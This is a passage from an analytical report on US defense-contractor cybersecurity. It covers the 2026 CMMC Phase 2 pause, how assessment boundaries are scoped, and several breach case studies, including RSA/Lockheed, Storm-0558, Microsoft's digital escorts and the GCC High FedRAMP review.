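Four months later, on July 13, 2026, the Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, Michael Duffey, suspended Phase 2 of the rollout, which would have begun requiring outside assessments on November 10. Davies blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and said there were too few assessors to meet the deadline (War Department, 2026). Her memo called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the industrial base rapidly, according to Ramish and Prince in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*.

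The National Law Review explains that while the suspension lasts, program managers may require only Level 1 or Level 2 self-assessments, not C3PAO assessments or Level 3 assessments by DIBCAC. Clause 7012 and NIST SP 800-171 still apply. The Department also kept the right to inspect contractors itself, in person or through documents, and Davies said it could do so at any time, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*.

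Davies gave a new CMMC Reform Task Force 60 days to review the whole program. The task force drew on the Department's acquisition, intelligence, legal and information offices, the Small Business Administration and the White House. Davies would not name its members but promised to make its report public. She said the recommendations could range from small changes to an overhaul.

The Department also asked companies for their views. The task force said it intended to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens" on small, medium and non-traditional companies (quoted in SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026).

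The Department received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and more than 3,000 people attended meetings around the country. Davies said on September 9 that more than half of the respondents favored the pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). The respondents chose to answer a request about reducing burdens, so this figure doesn't measure opinion across the industry. Assessors, who stood to lose business, asked how anyone would now prove that contractors were following federal policy. Davies conceded that the Department still had to resolve this.

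She objected to CMMC's cost and its reliance on point-in-time checks. She also said it was all about data and did nothing to help a manufacturer keep its production line running through an attack.

By then the Department had made the suspension binding on its contracting staff through a class deviation, an instruction that changes how officials apply the acquisition rules across a group of contracts. John Tenaglia, who heads the Department's pricing and contracting policy, issued it on September 3. It told contracting officers to remove outside assessment requirements from open solicitations and existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

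The task force's ideas came out in October through reporting by Federal News Network. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) described short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a summary by a security company that sells CMMC services, lists some of them:

- more consistent guidance for assessors, and clearer explanations of which systems need protection
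- better marking of CUI by the government
- credit for work that a company has already done under other security frameworks
- different deadlines for fixing some gaps
- a move to Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171, which NIST issued in 2024
- possibly, a narrower restart of Phase 2

As of the end of October, the Department had not approved any of these options or set a new date. On November 18, small contractors told a House subcommittee what they wanted from the review. MeriTalk reports that Lyndon Lattie, head of the five-person company SmartCert, said the task force had concluded that clearer marking of CUI would do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs.

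### Who saves money from the pause

Small manufacturers say they have to choose between paying for security paperwork and growing. Callye Keen, chief executive of the Virginia manufacturer Kform, told reporters that every year he had to decide whether to buy equipment, hire an engineer or meet CMMC. Kelly Loeffler, the head of the SBA, said the program was pushing "mission-critical small businesses" out of defense work, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026). If enough specialist suppliers leave, the Department could have no one to make the parts whose drawings the program protects.

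Cost estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things. The Department's figures for an assessment, published with the 2021 redesign, ranged from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type. Lattie's company received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor's fee and any repairs it needed to pass. The SBA estimated the cost to a small business at $593,800 if it needs a third-party assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself.

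The two SBA figures weaken the case for the pause. On those estimates, a company that switches to self-assessment saves around $205,000, which is a lot for a five-person firm, but still pays about 65 percent of the full cost. The responses to the Department's own request seem consistent with this. According to Hive Systems, internal summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from defense companies. Respondents frequently complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect. Some also named assessors' fees.

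Contractors have owed most of that work since the end of 2017 under clause 7012. If the pause saves a company much more than the cost of the assessment, some of the saving probably comes from security measures it had already promised but not put in place. But a company that expects an outside assessor must also write up its practices in a form the assessor will accept, and some of that effort does little to stop an intruder. In its response to the Department, the Cyber AB defended the use of private assessors but accepted that the program should cut duplicate documentation and inconsistent interpretations.

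Supporters of outside checks argue that relying on contractors' promises has already failed. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, told the Department that independent, in-person audits were "a fundamental necessity" and cited the intrusions since 2017. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, backed the pause because, it said, a shortage of C3PAOs was driving up prices. That shortage is as much a reason to add assessors, or to require fewer companies to use one, as it is to rely on self-assessment.

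The pause also leaves companies with a stronger motive to overstate their scores. Under the older system, a company could honestly report a poor score and remain eligible for many contracts, because it only needed a current score on file. CMMC introduced a minimum, so a company that gives itself 70 can't obtain even a conditional Level 2 status, while one that gives itself 110 can bid. The pause kept that minimum for self-assessments but removed the outside assessor who would have checked the score. Ramish and Prince expect more legal risk as a result, because the government will look harder at contractors' claims about their own security.

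Some companies will get an assessment anyway. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 78.2 percent of respondents to a summer 2026 Redspin survey were still working toward CMMC certification or already had a third-party Level 2 certificate. Redspin employs CMMC assessors, and the companies that answer its surveys are probably more interested in certification than most. Large contractors can demand certificates from their suppliers whatever the Department does, so the answers about them are more useful. Only 23.3 percent of these contractors said they were relaxing the requirement, and 39.5 percent hadn't decided.

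Under a narrower Phase 2, the available assessors could go to the suppliers with the most sensitive drawings. Other companies would still grade themselves, and the Department would need to do enough inspections of its own to make falsely reporting a score of 110 risky.

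## Where is the boundary of an accreditation drawn, and what gets in from outside it?

Under the CMMC rule, a contractor specifies before its assessment which systems, people and buildings the assessment will cover. The line around them is called the assessment boundary, and a score of 110 or a certificate applies only to what is inside it. While Phase 2 is suspended, the people who set the boundary at most companies also assess what is inside it.

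### How the rule sorts equipment

The rule in the Federal Register divides a company's assets into five categories. Assets are everything the company owns or relies on, including people and offices as well as computers. The examples below are typical of a manufacturer.

| Category | Example | What a Level 2 assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| CUI assets | A file server that holds weapon drawings | Checks all 110 requirements |
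| Security protection assets | The firewall, the system that collects security logs, the network administrators | Checks the requirements relevant to the protection they provide |
| Contractor risk managed assets | An office laptop that could hold CUI but that company policy keeps free of it | Reads the company's security plan, and makes a limited check if something raises doubts |
| Specialized assets | A computer-controlled milling machine, test equipment, equipment on loan from the government | Reads the security plan and checks nothing else |
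| Out-of-scope assets | A payroll server on a separate network | Nothing, though the company must be ready to justify leaving it out |

Contractor risk managed assets don't have to be separated from the computers that hold CUI. An office laptop can be on the same network as the drawings if the company has documented the policies that keep drawings off the laptop. If the assessor makes a limited check, it must not materially increase the assessment's length or cost. But a policy about where staff save files doesn't stop an intruder from using any laptop on that network to look for the file server.

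Specialized assets get the lightest review, although they can hold CUI under the rule. A milling machine needs instructions derived from the part's drawing, and many such machines run old software that can't support individual passwords or regular updates. If assessors applied all 110 requirements to them, many machine shops could never pass. The company must still list the machines in its inventory, put them on its network diagram and describe how it manages the risk. The Department introduced both of these categories in December 2021, and Crowell & Moring's *CMMC 2.0 Scoping Guidance Limits the Scope of Cybersecurity Assessments* (2021) noted that they could reduce the number of assets an assessor looks at.

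Level 3 is much stricter. Government assessors treat the risk managed laptops as CUI assets. They also check factory machines against the additional requirements, although a company may put another device in front of a machine to provide protection it lacks. The Level 3 boundary can be smaller than the Level 2 boundary, so a company can seek the higher status for one small network inside a larger one.

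An asset is out of scope only if it provides no protection for the assets that handle CUI and either can't handle CUI itself or is separated from those assets. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Scoping Guide Level 2* (2024) allows two kinds of separation. Physical separation means there is no connection, so someone has to carry data across by hand, for example on a USB drive. Logical separation means the machines are connected but software or network equipment, such as a firewall, blocks data from passing between them. Logical separation is cheaper and more convenient, but it lasts only as long as every firewall rule stays correct.

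### Outside IT firms and cloud services

Few small companies run their own IT, so the boundary usually has to include other firms. How the rule treats an outside provider depends on whether the provider holds CUI or security protection data, meaning logs, settings, lists of unfixed flaws, passwords and anything else that would help an attacker get in.

A cloud provider that holds CUI must meet the FedRAMP requirements in clause 7012. If it holds only security protection data, the assessor examines its service as a security protection asset. A provider that isn't a cloud company, such as a local firm that maintains its customers' computers, needs no certificate of its own, but the customer's assessment covers its services. Each provider must supply a document listing which requirements it handles and which the customer handles.

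A provider that holds neither type of data doesn't count as an external service provider under the rule. That makes sense for an online payroll service, but it also excludes most of the companies that write the software a contractor installs, even though their code runs inside the boundary.

An accreditation boundary and the connections across it have to be documented. The security plans that ILC Dover allegedly lacked should have described its connections to other systems, according to Legal 500. Without such a plan, an assessor has no starting point for asking what lies outside the boundary.

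### A 40-person enclave in a 500-person firm

Suppose a 500-person company makes sensors for airlines and for one military aircraft. Forty people work on the military contract. The company gives them their own file server and computers behind a firewall, moves all the CUI there, and seeks Level 2 status for that enclave alone. The other 460 employees keep working as before.

The firewall blocks ordinary traffic between the two networks, but the 40 people still work for the same company and use some of the same services. An intruder who has broken into an office computer could try several routes into the enclave.

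| Path | What the intruder could do | What an assessor would see |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identity system | Take over the server that checks everyone's password, then sign in as an enclave user | The server and the people who run it, but few of the office computers from which an intruder could attack it |
| Administrators' laptops | Steal the passwords of staff who manage both networks | The administrators, and their laptops if the company has listed them |
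| Managed service provider (an outside firm that runs IT) | Use the provider's remote maintenance tools | The provider's staff and services that support the enclave, but not its other customers |
| Software updates | Hide malicious code in an update that both networks install | Whether the company tracks and installs updates, but not how the vendor makes them |
| Email | Write to an enclave user from a colleague's real account | The protections on the enclave's side, but not the colleague's mailbox |
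| Remote desktop | Watch the screen and type commands while an employee works in the enclave from an office laptop | The enclave's side of the connection, but not the laptop |

An assessor would see part of every path but would often miss the place where the attack begins. The shared identity system is probably the most serious weakness. The Russian hackers of 2020 to 2022 targeted the servers that run such systems. If the sensor company's enclave uses the same accounts as the rest of the company, an intruder who copies the account database in the office network can get through the firewall as an authorized user. A separate identity system for the 40 would close that path, but the company would have to run two systems.

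With a remote desktop, an employee's laptop displays a computer inside the enclave, and only keystrokes, mouse movements and pictures of the screen cross the boundary. The rule puts the laptop out of scope, which is reasonable for files because none reach it. But someone who controls the laptop can record every drawing that appears on the screen. Multifactor authentication doesn't prevent this, because the intruder can wait until the employee has signed in.

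Shared services don't bring the whole company into the assessment. In the scoping guide's example, a central IT group maintains anti-malware software for everyone. The software, the staff who maintain it and the server that manages it could be in scope, but the rest of the IT department would not automatically be. The enclave may also "inherit" a requirement that the wider company meets on its behalf, unless something inside the enclave stops the requirement from being met.

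A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on the separation. Suppose an attacker emails all 500 employees, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of letting the attacker in. The chance that at least one of the 40 enclave users does so is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 percent, though stricter security for those users should lower it. For the other 460 employees, the chance is more than 99.9 percent. If the separation is perfect, the attacker has a 55 percent chance of reaching the enclave. If an intruder in the office network has an even chance of crossing over, the total rises to about 78 percent. If the separation exists only on the network diagram, the attacker is almost certain to succeed, just as if there were no enclave.

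### Small boundaries and their limits

Keeping the boundary small saves money, since much of the cost of compliance depends on how many computers and people are inside it. NIST permits a small boundary because a company that isolates its CUI can protect it adequately without raising security everywhere to a level that the rest of its business doesn't need.

A small boundary also has a security benefit. At QinetiQ, investigators never got their detection software running across the whole network. With only 40 users, a technician could fix each computer by hand. A company can also impose rules on 40 people that 500 would not tolerate, such as bans on web browsing and personal devices. Complete disconnection reportedly kept the most sensitive Joint Strike Fighter files out of intruders' reach.

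The strongest objection to a boundary around CUI is how much it leaves out. It excludes the company's own airline sensors, which might share most of their physics with the military version. It would also exclude an AI company's model weights if the company had developed them without a government contract. Much of what the Russian hackers took, such as email and personnel files, could be kept outside an enclave without breaking any rule.

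Separation also tends to weaken with use. An engineer inside the enclave may send a drawing to a colleague outside when asking for help, or an administrator may open the firewall for an afternoon and forget to close it. The rule requires a new assessment after a significant change in the boundary, such as a merger or a network expansion. The annual affirmation can cover smaller changes that follow the company's existing security plan, and nobody outside the company has to check the firewall again for three years.

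An enclave with its own accounts, its own administrators and no remote access from office laptops is probably safer for CUI than a moderately well-run network of 500. An enclave that shares accounts and administrators with the rest of the firm and allows remote access from office laptops can earn the same status, but it mainly reduces the size of the assessment.

### Why marking decides the scope

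The sensor company could draw its boundary only because it knew which files were CUI. As Kate Growley, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, said in Federal News Network's *CMMC review* (2026), "CMMC follows the data." If the government marks too much or too little information as CUI, the boundary will be wrong however carefully the company draws it.

Federal officials began standardizing these labels in 2010, and the National Archives now lists more than 100 types of CUI, from defense technical information to archaeological resources. Some Defense officials put a CUI marking in the header or footer of all their email by default, according to Alex Major, a government contracts lawyer. If one of those emails reaches a salesperson among the 460, the company has to decide whether its office email system now holds CUI. Accepting the marking could bring the whole system into scope, but ignoring it means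 that an employee has overruled a government marking, which could expose the company to liability under the False Claims Act.

Most companies seem to draw the boundary widely to be safe. The SBA's Office of Advocacy told the CMMC task force that contractors who can't tell what is CUI generally put everything inside the boundary, and that the Department had sometimes treated public information as CUI. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a group of commercial technology companies, said large contractors require Level 2 from every subcontractor, even machine shops that never touch CUI, because they fear getting the scope wrong in an audit. These groups want lower costs for the companies they represent, but audits, including one by the Department's inspector general in 2026, have also found that the Department marks CUI badly.

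Missing labels are the greater security risk, because sensitive files can sit on a network that no assessor examines. Contractors also create CUI. A company may receive few marked documents but produce test reports and drawings that qualify. If the contract doesn't specify what CUI to expect, the company's engineers have to decide whether their work qualifies.

Small contractors described the practical effects to a House Small Business subcommittee on November 18, 2026. According to MeriTalk, witnesses said inconsistent markings can lead a company to secure an entire data package, and every system that handles it, when only a small part needs protection. Allison Giddens of Win-Tech asked the agencies to mark CUI accurately at the source. She also wanted subcontractors to be able to ask the government questions directly and get answers by a set deadline, because a supplier's questions now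 usually have to go through the companies above it.

Lyndon Lattie of SmartCert and Dave Dimlich, president of the IT reseller SD3IT, suggested secure online environments where suppliers could work on sensitive files without storing them. The existing rules allow this, since the Department said in its Federal Register replies to public comments that a subcontractor needs no CMMC assessment if it keeps FCI and CUI off its own systems during the work. A five-person firm could avoid most of the cost of an enclave by using someone else's.

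Machinists would still need printed drawings, and the scoping guide counts paper documents as stored CUI. Hosting also puts many suppliers' work in one place, making it a better target.

### RSA's tokens and Lockheed Martin

Lockheed Martin makes the F-35 and is one of the largest cleared contractors. In 2011 attackers tried to get into its network with information they had stolen from RSA, a security company that supplied Lockheed's login tokens.

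RSA's SecurID tokens are small devices that display a new numeric code about once a minute. The token calculates the code from the time and a secret number called a seed. A server at the customer's office has the same seed and does the same calculation, so a matching code is evidence that the person signing in has the token. But anyone who obtains the seed can calculate the codes without the token. An attacker who also knows who the token belongs to and that person's username and PIN can sign in from anywhere.

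RSA disclosed in March 2011 that intruders had stolen information related to SecurID. By RSA's account, they had emailed employees a spreadsheet, and one employee retrieved the email from a junk mail folder and opened the attachment. The spreadsheet exploited a flaw in Adobe Flash that Adobe had not yet fixed. Lockheed detected an attack on its network that May. In June, Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, confirmed that the attackers had used the stolen information against Lockheed. General Keith Alexander, who then led the National Security Agency, attributed the RSA theft to China at a Senate hearing in 2012.

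Lockheed said it stopped the attack and that no customer, program or employee data was compromised. Steve Adegbite, one of its security directors, later explained that the intruder had signed in with a business partner's genuine credentials, including the token code. Lockheed's analysts at first took the user for a new colleague, but became suspicious when the user tried to reach data unrelated to that person's work.

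The attackers crossed the boundary between Lockheed and its supplier, then entered through another company's account. An assessment of Lockheed would almost certainly have missed the weakness. Assessors would have asked whether remote users needed a second proof of identity, watched someone enter a code and marked the requirement as met. Under today's scoping rules, they would also have examined Lockheed's token server as a security protection asset.

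It is harder to say whether RSA's own network falls inside the boundary. The seeds look like security protection data, since they would help an attacker get in, and that might bring RSA's service into the assessment. But a manufacturer that sells a device and keeps a copy of its secret may not appear in the customer's security plan, and the customer might not even know the copy exists. In 2023 the hackers known as Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get past their victims' own login checks in a comparable way.

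Lockheed saved its data by monitoring activity inside its network. NIST SP 800-171 requires contractors to identify unauthorized use of their systems, so an assessor could confirm that Lockheed had analysts and logs. The assessor would find it much harder to judge in advance whether those analysts would notice one partner reading the wrong files.

### An Australian firm four tiers down

Five years later, an intruder stole data on the F-35 and other military equipment from an Australian aerospace engineering company with about 50 employees. Mitchell Clarke of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, described the case at a conference in Sydney in October 2017. The firm was four levels down the subcontracting chain, and one person, nine months into the job, ran all its IT.

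The intruder got in around July 2016 through a flaw in the firm's IT helpdesk website that the firm had left unpatched for a year. The website connected to the main file server with an administrator account for the entire network, so anyone who controlled the website could also get into the file server. All the servers also shared a local administrator password. The intruder may not have needed the flaw, because other internet-facing services still accepted default logins such as "admin" with the password "admin".

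The intruder took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35, the P-8 patrol aircraft, the C-130 transport, a guided bomb kit and several Australian naval vessels. Some of the data was subject to US export controls. The agency learned of the theft in November 2016 from a partner organization. The Australian government said the material was commercially sensitive but not classified. It did not publicly identify the attacker, so this may not have been a state operation.

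The intruder did not need access to the main contractor's network, because the protected information had already left it legitimately through a series of subcontracts. Even a thorough assessment of the main firm would have covered only its own systems, not a helpdesk website four companies away.

An assessment of the small firm would have been far more useful. A competent assessor who asked for its vulnerability scan results would probably have found the old flaw, or found that there were no scans. Self-assessment is less promising, because the overworked person who left the default passwords in place would also have done the assessment.

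In the American system, the company directly above a subcontractor decides which accreditation level the subcontractor needs. The Department of Defense has no automated tool that lets companies higher up the chain see a supplier's status, though the supplier may share it. A firm at the top may therefore have to trust several other companies' judgments about who holds its drawings.

A hosted enclave might have prevented most of this loss. If the Australian engineers had opened the files on a main contractor's system, the firm's own server would have held much less to steal. The intruder could still have watched their screens, but copying 30 gigabytes that way would have taken much longer.

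## What does a FedRAMP High authorization cover, and how have authorized clouds fared?

A contractor that stores CUI in a commercial cloud depends on the cloud provider's security as well as its own. FedRAMP is the government's program for checking those providers' security. The Obama administration created it in 2011, and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. Like a CMMC Status, a FedRAMP authorization covers only a particular service, such as an email system, not everything the provider does.

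### How the level is set

The level depends on how much harm would follow if outsiders read the data, altered it or made it unavailable. The worst of the three harms normally sets the level. Schellman's *FedRAMP Baselines Explained* (2026) describes how the level determines the baseline, the minimum set of security controls the provider must put in place.

| Baseline | Harm if protection fails | Controls under Revision 4 | Controls now, under Revision 5 |
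|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | 125 | 156 |
| Moderate | Serious | 325 | 323 |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | 421 | 410 |

FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation* lists the current counts. High has 87 more controls than Moderate, or about a quarter more. One added control requires the provider to isolate security functions from the rest of the system, and another requires evidence that ties an action to the person who took it. All three baselines draw on NIST SP 800-53, the control catalog from which NIST also derived the 110 requirements for contractors.

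According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *FedRAMP Revision 5 Explained*, FedRAMP chose the controls by scoring each one on how well it prevents, detects or responds to the methods in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of techniques that real attackers use. But a service's Moderate or High rating depends only on how much harm a loss would cause, not on who wants the data. A foreign intelligence service may therefore care more about a diplomat's Moderate mailbox than about most High systems.

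The baselines also leave out the controls on how an organization manages security as a whole, which remain the agency's responsibility, according to FedRAMP's *Rev 5 baselines have been approved and released* (2023). Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that FedRAMP now certifies services by class under a redesign called 20x, with Class C closest to the old Moderate level.

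### Who assesses and who authorizes

Under the agency path, which many services have taken, the provider hires and pays an assessment firm that FedRAMP has approved. The firm tests the service against the baseline and writes a report. An agency that wants the service then does its own review and decides whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP's staff examine the result, and if they approve it, the service is listed as authorized on the FedRAMP Marketplace, a government website. Other agencies can then reuse the same evidence.

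Reusing a security review saves agencies much work, but a mistake in the first review affects every agency that relies on it. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported that around 2020 GAO found that agency reviews were sometimes poor and that FedRAMP had authorized many of the services anyway.

The Department of Defense adds its own rules for clouds that hold its data, and it sorts that data by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. People who handle this data must be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Department's IT agency, reviews the providers' security plans.

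Contractors' cloud providers face a lower standard, because clause 7012 requires only security equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, and a provider can claim to meet that requirement without holding a FedRAMP authorization. Microsoft sold its GCC High service to defense contractors, including Boeing, for years before FedRAMP authorized it.

### Storm-0558 and the stolen key

In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts, tied the hackers to the Chinese government.

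When someone signs in to a cloud email service, an identity system checks their credentials and issues a token, a piece of data that the mail server accepts as proof of identity. The identity system signs each token with a secret key, and the mail server checks the signature. Anyone who steals the key can make tokens for other people's accounts. Multifactor authentication doesn't prevent this, because the thief never has to sign in.

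Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and intended to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after the manual process led to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

A consumer key still should not have given access to government mailboxes. But Microsoft had started listing the valid keys for consumer and business accounts in one place, because customers wanted a common service, and it did not adequately update the software that applications used to tell the two kinds of key apart. Exchange Online therefore accepted business-account tokens that the hackers had signed with the consumer key.

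The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department found the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written a detection rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged applications that opened mailboxes in unusual ways. On June 15 they noticed odd activity, and the rule set off several alerts the next day. The alerts could have been false alarms, as some had been before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft. Microsoft took another ten days to work out that the hackers were forging tokens.

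The rule depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium license. Few if any other victims had that license, and the Commerce Department did not. Microsoft told Commerce on June 23 that the hackers had taken data two days earlier, but logs that Microsoft provided later showed that the first access was on June 6. Commerce could not check the dates itself because Microsoft had not collected the detailed logs for customers without the license.

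As of March 2024, Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023 it posted a theory that the key had leaked through a crash dump, a file that records a program's state when it fails. It soon realized it had no evidence that a crash dump had contained the key, but did not correct the post for six months. The Board also described a 2021 intrusion in which the same group entered Microsoft's corporate network through the laptop of an engineer at a company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the key theft but has no direct evidence. Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the 2011 theft of RSA's token secrets.

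### Would an assessor have caught it?

At the federal agencies, the hackers entered Microsoft's Government Community Cloud (GCC), according to ProPublica. FedRAMP had authorized GCC for Moderate-impact data, so the breach doesn't show that a High service failed. The authorization also predated the current baselines, which FedRAMP approved on May 30, 2023, when the hackers were already reading mail.

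Microsoft's security plan and the assessors' test results are not public, so the table below is a reconstruction of what a careful assessor might have found.

| Weakness | Possible test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The 2016 key still worked two years after its planned retirement | Compare the planned dates with the keys in use | A failure, if the consumer key system was in scope |
| Business mailboxes accepted tokens signed with a consumer key | Ask Microsoft to sign a test token with a consumer key, then try it on a business mailbox | A failure, but few assessors would think to try it |
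| Most customers lacked the log that exposed the hackers | Check that the service records the required events | Probably a pass |
| The acquired engineer's laptop was compromised | None, if the assessment covered only the email service | No finding |

An ordinary sign-in test would have missed the token-checking flaw because the system handled genuine users correctly. Even after the intrusion, CISA could not reproduce the forgery without the stolen key. To find the flaw, an assessor would have needed Microsoft's help and a reason to suspect that particular mistake.

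The old key would have been easier to catch. The control on managing cryptographic keys in NIST's catalog leaves many details to each organization. An assessor could have held Microsoft to its own March 2021 date for retiring the key if Microsoft had written that date into the documents under review and the consumer system was inside the boundary. Microsoft had built that system separately, more than 20 years earlier, so an assessor of a government email service had little obvious reason to look there.

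The Board found that the government's requirements did not consistently include sound practices for managing keys or issuing tokens, and it did not identify a FedRAMP control that Microsoft had failed. The gap in the requirements was not specific to Moderate, so the 87 additional High controls might not have covered it either. The Board wrote that the hackers could open "essentially any" Exchange Online account, but it did not say whether that included GCC High, which Microsoft offers for more sensitive data.

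Better protections already existed. Google, for example, records many of the credentials it issues in a database, so it can reject a credential it never issued, even one with a valid signature. Each technical measure the Board recommended was already in use by at least one major cloud provider. The Board urged FedRAMP to re-examine old authorizations, hold special reviews of services in high-impact situations, and require providers to give customers security logs at no extra charge.

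Its harshest criticism was of Microsoft's security culture, which it called inadequate. An assessment of one service is unlikely to reveal that a company puts new features ahead of security, especially when the baseline omits the controls on managing security across the organization.

### Engineers in China and their escorts

Two years later, ProPublica reported that engineers in China had been helping to maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The Department's citizenship rule should have kept them away from sensitive data. Microsoft dealt with the rule by employing "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances who worked as go-betweens.

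An engineer in China would file a request for work such as installing an update or changing a firewall. An escort would accept the request, meet the engineer on a video call, and enter the engineer's commands into the government's system.

Many escorts could not tell what the commands did. The staffing company Insight Global advertised an escort job that started at $18 an hour and required a secret clearance but listed technical skills only as preferred. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's staff in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts "would have no idea" if a malicious program had a harmless name.

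NIST's guidance for maintenance staff without clearances called for escorts who were cleared and technically qualified. An assessor can easily verify a clearance, but has to test an escort to find out whether they understand firewall commands. The engineers in China never logged in, so the citizenship requirement applied to the escorts who typed commands for them. CMMC's exemption for remote-desktop laptops follows similar reasoning.

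Indy Crowley, who helped persuade officials to accept the arrangement, argued that the government already bought software from vendors who couldn't guarantee that only US citizens had written the code. He also said hiring enough citizens would have made the cloud too expensive. The comparison is fair only up to a point, because a vendor can test a software update before release and send the same one to many customers, while a command entered into one government system may take effect at once.

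Microsoft said its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it used automated code reviews and an internal approval process. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president, said audit logs could reveal problems. ProPublica found no proof that an escorted engineer had attacked the government, though outsiders would have a hard time knowing.

The escorts surprised officials. John Sherman, the Defense Department's former chief information officer, said he probably should have known about them. Yet a former Insight Global contractor had complained to a department hotline in 2024. DISA's inspector general closed that case and referred the information to the agency's managers.

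Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement. ProPublica then obtained the security plan that the company had submitted to DISA in February 2025, which DISA accepted. In a few paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, Microsoft explained that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel". The plan did not mention that these people could be foreigners working abroad, or that a staffing company might employ the escorts.

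Kratos, which Microsoft paid to assess the service, said it assessed whether a company had documented its controls accurately. It did not say whether its assessors knew about the foreign staff. Sherman called the episode "a case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". A reviewer who reads about unscreened staff could ask where they live, but only after noticing that the question matters.

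Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds in July 2025, as Nextgov reported, and indicated it would do the same for other federal customers. Amazon and Oracle told ProPublica they didn't use staff in China for federal work, and Google said it had no escort program. In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers in China had planted anything in the code. He said Microsoft's program had been designed to comply with contracting rules but had exposed the Department to "unacceptable risk", according to ProPublica.

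The next month the Department changed its cloud security guide to bar staff from adversarial countries from working on its cloud systems, even under escort, according to ProPublica. Escorts must be technically qualified in the systems they give others access to, and providers must log who took part, the foreign worker's country of origin and the commands they ran. Assessors can now ask for those logs, but someone still has to read them and recognize a harmful command.

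### Five years of reviewing GCC High

GCC High is a group of Microsoft 365 services for sensitive unclassified data. The Justice Department approved it in early 2020 after an outside firm assessed it, and it reached FedRAMP that April. In March 2026 ProPublica published an account of what followed, based on internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

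FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where each service encrypted data as it moved between servers, but agreed to start with Exchange Online. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where data was encrypted and decrypted. The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided that detail.

A former reviewer said that two assessment firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, had told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get the information they needed. Coalfire declined to comment. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and said Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which Kratos disputed.

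In October 2023, a few months after the Storm-0558 intrusion, FedRAMP's acting head, Brian Conrad, ended the review. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions. He told Microsoft it would have to start again if it still wanted an authorization. Justice officials, whose department already relied on GCC High, pressed FedRAMP to approve it.

A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team, which got through only two services, Exchange Online and Teams. The team found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for flaws and whether it fixed them on time, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks. According to the team's summary, a refusal would have affected several agencies already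 using the product.

Microsoft denies withholding information and says it provided comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and has met the conditions of the authorization. John Bergin, its liaison with FedRAMP, said there was no standard for the diagrams, so something was always missing. He also argued that FedRAMP should have taken its complaints to Kratos, because FedRAMP approves the assessment firms. His objection to how FedRAMP ran the process is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the encryption worked.

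The reviewers found gaps but could not tell whether GCC High was secure, and ProPublica did not connect any theft to those gaps. A provider can also deliberately mislead its assessors. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former Accenture employee who allegedly hid a cloud platform's deficiencies during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which reported the matter itself, faces no charges.

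GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. Many agencies lack the staff to do that. FedRAMP has shrunk to about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade.

A small manufacturer has even less capacity to check. GCC High may still be safer for its drawings than a server maintained by one overworked employee, and Justice officials saw the cloud as an improvement on the government's old data centers. But the manufacturer would be relying on an authorization that covers a group of services, and the final review team had examined two of them.

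## Does continuous monitoring fix what a periodic authorization misses?

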